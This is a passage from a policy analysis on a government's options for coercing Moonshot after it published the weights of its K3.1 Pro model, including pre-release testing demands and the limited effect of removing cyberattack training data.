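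Even a threat to bankrupt Moonshot would therefore give the coercer no leverage to enforce the recall. Moonshot's best response would be to make a show of trying to comply, or to ignore the demand and prepare for the punishment. The coercer might punish Moonshot anyway to frighten other developers, who would learn not to publish weights, but this would not recover the model.

A government that dropped the word "recall" could still ask for several things:

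- Moonshot could stop hosting the weights, and large sites could remove their copies. This would slow casual users but not a determined hacker.
- It could refuse dangerous requests, or suspend accounts, on the version it runs on its own computers. It controls that service completely.
- Cloud companies could refuse to run the model for customers they have not identified. The largest models need expensive chips, so this would inconvenience many users, though a well-funded group could buy its own.
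- Moonshot could test its next model for agreed dangers and keep the weights private if it failed.

The last demand is the most useful, because Moonshot can meet it in full and outsiders can see whether it has published the files, though they would find it harder to check whether the tests were honest. The demand is also deterrent, so Moonshot would not have to publicly reverse anything. But Beijing might forbid Moonshot to obey a foreign order, under rules China's commerce ministry issued in 2021.

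Another option is to ask a developer to make a model safer before publishing it, but the benefit may be modest. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, still well above the previous model's 33 percent. Someone with the weights may also be able to train the missing material back in.

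The timing of a demand would have mattered more than the size of the punishment. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after releasing the model, and during those days it could have met a demand to keep the weights private by not uploading the files.
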